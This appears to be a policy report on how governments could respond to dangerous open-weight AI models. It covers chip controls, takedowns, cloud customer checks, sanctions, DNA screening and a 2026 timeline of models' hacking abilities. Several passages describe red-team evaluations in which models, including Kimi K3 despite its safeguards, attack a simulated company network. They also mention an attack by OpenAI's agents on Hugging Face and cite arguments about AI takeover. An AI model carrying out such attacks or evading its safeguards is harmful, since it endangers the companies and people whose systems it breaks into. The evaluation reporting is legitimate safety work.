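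Other features of the tests make open models look safer than they are. AISI did not tune the open models for the best performance, as a determined attacker might. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If a model completes an attack in one try out of ten, and the tries are independent, 22 tries give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. AISI put the cost of one long attempt with GLM-5.2 at about $46, so 22 would cost around $1,000. Real companies are harder targets than the simulated ones, though, because they may have staff and alarms that would notice failed attempts.

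The lag is also measured from a closed model's release. Honest summaries of internal use under SB 53 could give officials earlier notice, which is a good reason to strengthen them.

Most of these figures concern hacking or general ability, and the lag for biological weapons could be quite different. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, but it did not check whether the answers were correct. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed between June and August 2025 that their models often outperformed human experts in biology. If the lag of 4 to 10 months estimated for other abilities also holds for biology, open models would have reached that level between late 2025 and mid-2026.

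### Which powers already exist?

The table lists the main actions the US government could take. Some of them need no new law.

| Action | Who would act, and under what authority | Status | When it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit chip exports | Commerce Department, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | In use; tightened November 2026 | Before a model is trained |
| Agree on restraint with a developer's home government | The president and diplomats | Possible now | Before release |
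| Test models and publish warnings | CAISI, with its existing research role | In use | Before and after release |
| Get hosting sites to remove files | Any agency may ask; copyright owners may demand it | Possible now; no general power to order it | After release |
| Make cloud companies check their customers | Commerce Department, under emergency economic powers | Proposed in 2024 for foreign customers | After release |
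| Ban dealings with foreign developers | Commerce and Treasury, under emergency economic powers | Powers exist; officials have threatened sanctions | Mainly after release |
| Prosecute people who misuse models | Prosecutors, under computer-crime and other criminal laws | In use | After an attempt or a crime |
| Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Federal agencies, through conditions on research money | Partial; a duty on all sellers would need legislation | At any time |

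### Before the weights come out

Governments have the most influence over a model while its developer is deciding whether to publish it. California can already penalise a large frontier developer that publishes weights in breach of its own safety framework. A stronger law could require outside tests before release, or limit who gets the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes such an intermediate approach, in which a model's degree of openness depends on the risks it poses.

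American courts might object to a licensing scheme on free-speech grounds. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, and advises legislators to include free-speech protections in any licensing law in case they do. Clear criteria, a short deadline for the decision and quick access to a judge would help, and would also make it harder for officials to delay a competitor of a company they favour.

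Export law offers little help with published weights. An exporter can refuse to send a file to a particular country, but a public download has no list of buyers to check. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of some closed models' weights, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that it broadly exempted weights anyone could download. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. Just Security, a law and policy site, says that controls on open models would also do little about misuse at home.

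The United States can do more about the chips that developers use to train models. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule on overseas data centres to stop Chinese companies and others from getting around chip restrictions by using computers abroad. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule covers data centres in more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Chip exporters and data centres must investigate who owns or controls their customers.

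Chip controls could lengthen the lag by making the next open model slower or more expensive to train. Once a model exists, they only make it harder to run on a large scale. Companies can also get around the controls by smuggling chips, renting them through intermediaries, buying Chinese ones or training more efficiently. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and almost four years later Chinese developers still came within months of the best American models. The lag might have been shorter without the controls, but no one can observe that.

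Developers of closed models can themselves try to slow copying. One method of copying is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, which may give a competitor some of the stronger model's abilities at a lower cost. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic reported large-scale attempts to distil its Claude models in October 2026 and made it harder to extract their reasoning. How much such measures lengthen the lag depends on how much Chinese developers rely on distillation, which American companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate.

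### Would China hold back a dangerous model?

China could stop Z.ai or Moonshot from publishing weights far more easily than the United States could. Both companies operate in China, and its government already restricts exports of some technologies. In 2020 it restricted exports of the kind of recommendation algorithm TikTok uses, which let it obstruct a forced sale of the app.

China has not settled how it will treat open models. In a speech on July 17, 2026, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) warns against reading that encouragement as a decision to accept any risk, since Chinese policy has long demanded both development and security.

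The United States and China might be able to reach a limited agreement, because China also has hospitals and banks to protect and neither country can recall a published model. Both could promise to test models for a short list of abilities, such as help with biological weapons, and to delay the release of any model that exceeded agreed limits. In November 2024 they agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, so they can agree on some AI risks despite their rivalry. A promise about model releases would be easier to check than that one, because anyone can see when a company publishes its weights.

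American policy makes such an agreement harder to reach. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the United States needed more open models to compete with China (Revell (2026), in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a request for restraint was meant to help American companies catch up. An agreement between the two countries would also not cover developers elsewhere, such as France's Mistral.

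### After the weights come out

Most people download models from a few websites, and the largest, Hugging Face, is based in New York. An official can ask it to remove a file, and it may agree if the file breaks the site's rules. But the US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing other people's speech, so a request backed by threats might be illegal if model weights count as speech.

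In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody put them on a file-sharing network. Meta tried to remove them from circulation by sending copyright complaints to websites, and GitHub took down a tool for downloading them, but copies kept circulating. Meta had a stronger legal position than a government would have against a developer that publishes a model deliberately, because Meta had never allowed the public to share the files.

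Removing a model from a popular site would still deter casual users and companies that want a trustworthy copy. Removal would be most useful in the first hours, before many people had downloaded the model. A criminal group that wanted the model would probably find another copy.

Cloud companies may be a better place to intervene. The largest open models need expensive hardware, and CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented servers with some of Nvidia's most powerful chips. Most criminals would also have to rent hardware to run the best models. Cloud companies could check customers' identities, keep records for investigators and close accounts they linked to attacks. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls that fail to achieve their aims, but it also suggests looking to the businesses that provide access to models.

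In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. It had not finished the rule when President Biden left office a year later. The November 2026 chip rule includes customer checks, but it mainly concerns who trains advanced models, so it would not catch an American who rented a server to run a downloaded model.

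Attackers could get around checks on cloud customers by using stolen accounts or foreign providers, and they may eventually not need a cloud company at all. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card lagged the best models by a year or less. The checks may therefore give defenders months, and would be much less useful after that. They would also reduce privacy if companies had to inspect what their customers were doing.

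The government could instead restrict dealings with the developer. In July, Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese model makers (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). Lawfare, a site on law and national security, describes a related idea to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The Commerce Department can also ban transactions in technology from foreign adversaries, and in 2024 it used that power to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. That ban was effective partly because antivirus software quickly becomes useless without updates, whereas a downloaded AI model keeps its abilities.

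The emergency law behind these powers does not let the president restrict the import or export of "informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok partly for that reason, and a company using a free Chinese model could make a similar argument.

A milder option is the Entity List, which names foreign companies that Americans need a licence to supply with certain goods and technology. A panel of US agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies. The administration had the authority to add them but held off to avoid friction with China, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

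Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List might not have affected downloads much, because the list mainly restricts what Americans send to a company. The United States listed Z.ai in January 2025, yet in 2026 CAISI downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and tested it. SiliconANGLE relays a report that a listing would in effect have barred American companies from using a developer's models without a licence, but that seems too strong.

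Governments can prosecute people for what they do with a model without restricting who may have it. Breaking into a computer is a crime whether the attacker uses an open model, a closed one or none. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, to produce and distribute obscene images of children, and they did not need a law about AI models to do so. But prosecution normally comes after somebody has done harm or tried to, and police often cannot identify or arrest attackers in other countries.

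Governments can also warn people about open models. This is the one task that publication makes easier, because evaluators can download the weights and test them without asking the developer. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after the model came out. British and American evaluators were faster with Kimi K3. They published their joint assessment on July 23, a week after Moonshot offered the model online. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by July 27.

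Such warnings fill a gap in SB 53, which puts no duties on a company that has never trained a model above its computing threshold and may be hard to enforce against a company in Beijing. Federal policy has a gap too, since the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed models reportedly does not cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). The Tech Policy Press commentary *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers, like closed developers, should have to reduce foreseeable risks. Such a duty would work best on American developers that have not yet released their models.

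### Checks on DNA orders

Building a virus takes physical materials as well as instructions. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. If these checks work, they stop a dangerous order whichever model the customer used to plan it. For biological weapons, this screening is therefore a better response to an open model than most attempts to control the weights.

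Many suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009. In 2024 the White House issued a framework telling federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a revised version. Such a rule does not bind private buyers without federal funding, so a complete system would require every supplier to screen every order.

Existing checks on DNA orders have failed in tests. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had sent them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. A fix they developed with suppliers caught most of the redesigned toxins. Buyers may also turn to foreign suppliers or make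 DNA on machines in their own laboratories.

Hacking has no equivalent of the DNA supplier, because an attacker needs little more than a computer and an internet connection. Cloud companies come closest, but attackers won't need them once a good enough model runs on hardware they already own.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

During 2026, open models gained an ability that closed models already had. AISI had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control of it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and no defender tries to stop it.

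| Date in 2026 | What happened | What governments could still do |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a closed model, and gave selected defenders access | Restrict the closed model; help defenders; ask other countries to delay open equivalents |
| May | AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 | The same, with stronger evidence |
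| June 16 | Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 on average | The same, because GLM-5.2 could not finish the attack |
| July 23 | The joint assessment found that Kimi K3 had finished it in 1 of 10 attempts | Ask Moonshot or China to hold back the weights, due by July 27 |
| August 14 | Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks | Ask for a longer delay |
| From about August 28 | Z.ai's two-week delay was due to end | Check cloud customers; restrict dealings with Z.ai; prosecute attackers; fix software |

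Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3 by a date 111 days after Mythos Preview was announced. Kimi K3 was much less reliable than the best closed models, reaching step 17 on average where they reached step 28.5. GLM-5.3 was a closer match, and presumably the Zhipu model that roughly equalled Mythos Preview in the test the House chairs cited.

The warning about Mythos Preview was most useful in the spring. From April to July, officials could in principle have restricted the closed models that could finish the attack, and no downloadable model would have replaced them. Export law gave the Commerce Department one way to do this, and the department used it in June against Mythos Preview's successor. By then, chip controls were probably too late to affect Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, because their Chinese developers must already have had most of the computing power they needed.

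The evaluators issued their warning in July, four days before Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights. Their assessment described what the model could do but made no recommendation, and California had no authority over Moonshot, a company in Beijing. Moonshot was already offering the model online, and its safeguards did not stop evaluators from using it to attack the simulated network. Delaying publication of the weights would have let Moonshot keep some control over the model, but its customers would still have had access to this ability.

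Z.ai's own delay, which no foreign government had to order, is more encouraging. The company said GLM-5.3 was good enough at hacking to justify two more weeks of testing and stronger safeguards, and it gave only selected security partners access in the meantime (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay this way before (eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

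A two-week delay leaves little time to repair software. Every two weeks in September and October, maintainers fixed only about 50 of the flaws that Anthropic had found, and the backlog was in the thousands. Safeguards that Z.ai added during the delay would protect people only until users removed them, and the company acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights.

Open access then made security fixes riskier to publish. On October 29, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. Each attack cost about $1,000. The developers had published the fixes in Firefox's public code but had not yet shipped them to users. A shutdown order to Anthropic would not have helped, but faster delivery of updates would have.

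### Do restrictions cost more than they prevent?

Supporters of open models can cite a good example from July. When Hugging Face was investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on leading American models stopped them from helping, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead. A rule that kept GLM-5.2 off Hugging Face's computers would have made it harder for the company to respond to an attack by a closed model.

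Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence which stops one attack can then stop millions. Z.ai makes a similar case for its own models, which it says have found more than 2,400 flaws in open-source software, and it offers to scan such projects for their maintainers. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) concedes that modified copies of open models are hard to trace or withdraw, but says governments should not ban them because defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations back the letter. Some of them also have a commercial interest, since open models create demand for chips and cloud services.

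Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI thinks Delangue's argument overstates the benefit. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week, but a hospital can't. The record on software repairs supports him, because maintainers fell further behind as models found more flaws. But slow repairs are also a reason to give defenders better tools, and a hospital's software supplier may be able to use an open model when it can't get approval for a restricted one.

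Developers of closed models could meet part of this need by approving more defenders in advance to use models without the usual safeguards. If Hugging Face had already had such access, it might not have needed GLM-5.2. Approval schemes would have to approve people within minutes during an attack and include small organisations in many countries. Until they do, restrictions on open models will leave some defenders without a good substitute.

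Restrictions on closed models can also send customers to open ones. Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reported in July that sudden American limits on models from Anthropic and OpenAI had increased interest in Chinese alternatives. Senators quoted by CyberScoop said the share price of a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List had nearly doubled while Anthropic was under export controls. Other news could have moved the price, but the senators' wider point is sensible, because companies that fear suddenly losing a model have a reason to choose one that nobody can switch off.

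Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that banning Chinese models would invite retaliation and reduce the pressure on American companies to innovate. It compares such a ban with high tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices. The comparison works for ordinary uses of AI, where the main issue is competition, but less well for a model that could help somebody start an epidemic, because using that model could put people in other countries at risk, unlike driving a cheap car.

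Much of the disagreement concerns broad bans, which few people in the AI industry openly support. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies that his company ever asked for a ban on open weights and calls open weights without dangerous abilities a public good. Anthropic would profit if its open competitors disappeared, so its statements deserve some caution, but the distinction between models with and without dangerous abilities is useful. Restricting a model makes the most sense if it has a dangerous ability that no open model yet has, and if defenders can use the delay.

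Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues against rushing to ban open models, partly because it expects closed models to stay about six months ahead. If closed models reliably behave as intended and open ones turn out to be dangerous, it suggests, the closed models themselves could use those months to warn people and plan a response. The argument concerns AI systems taking over, not criminals using them, but in either case a lead helps only if people finish preparing before it runs out. In 2026, most repairs to software flaws were still unfinished when GLM-5.3 arrived.
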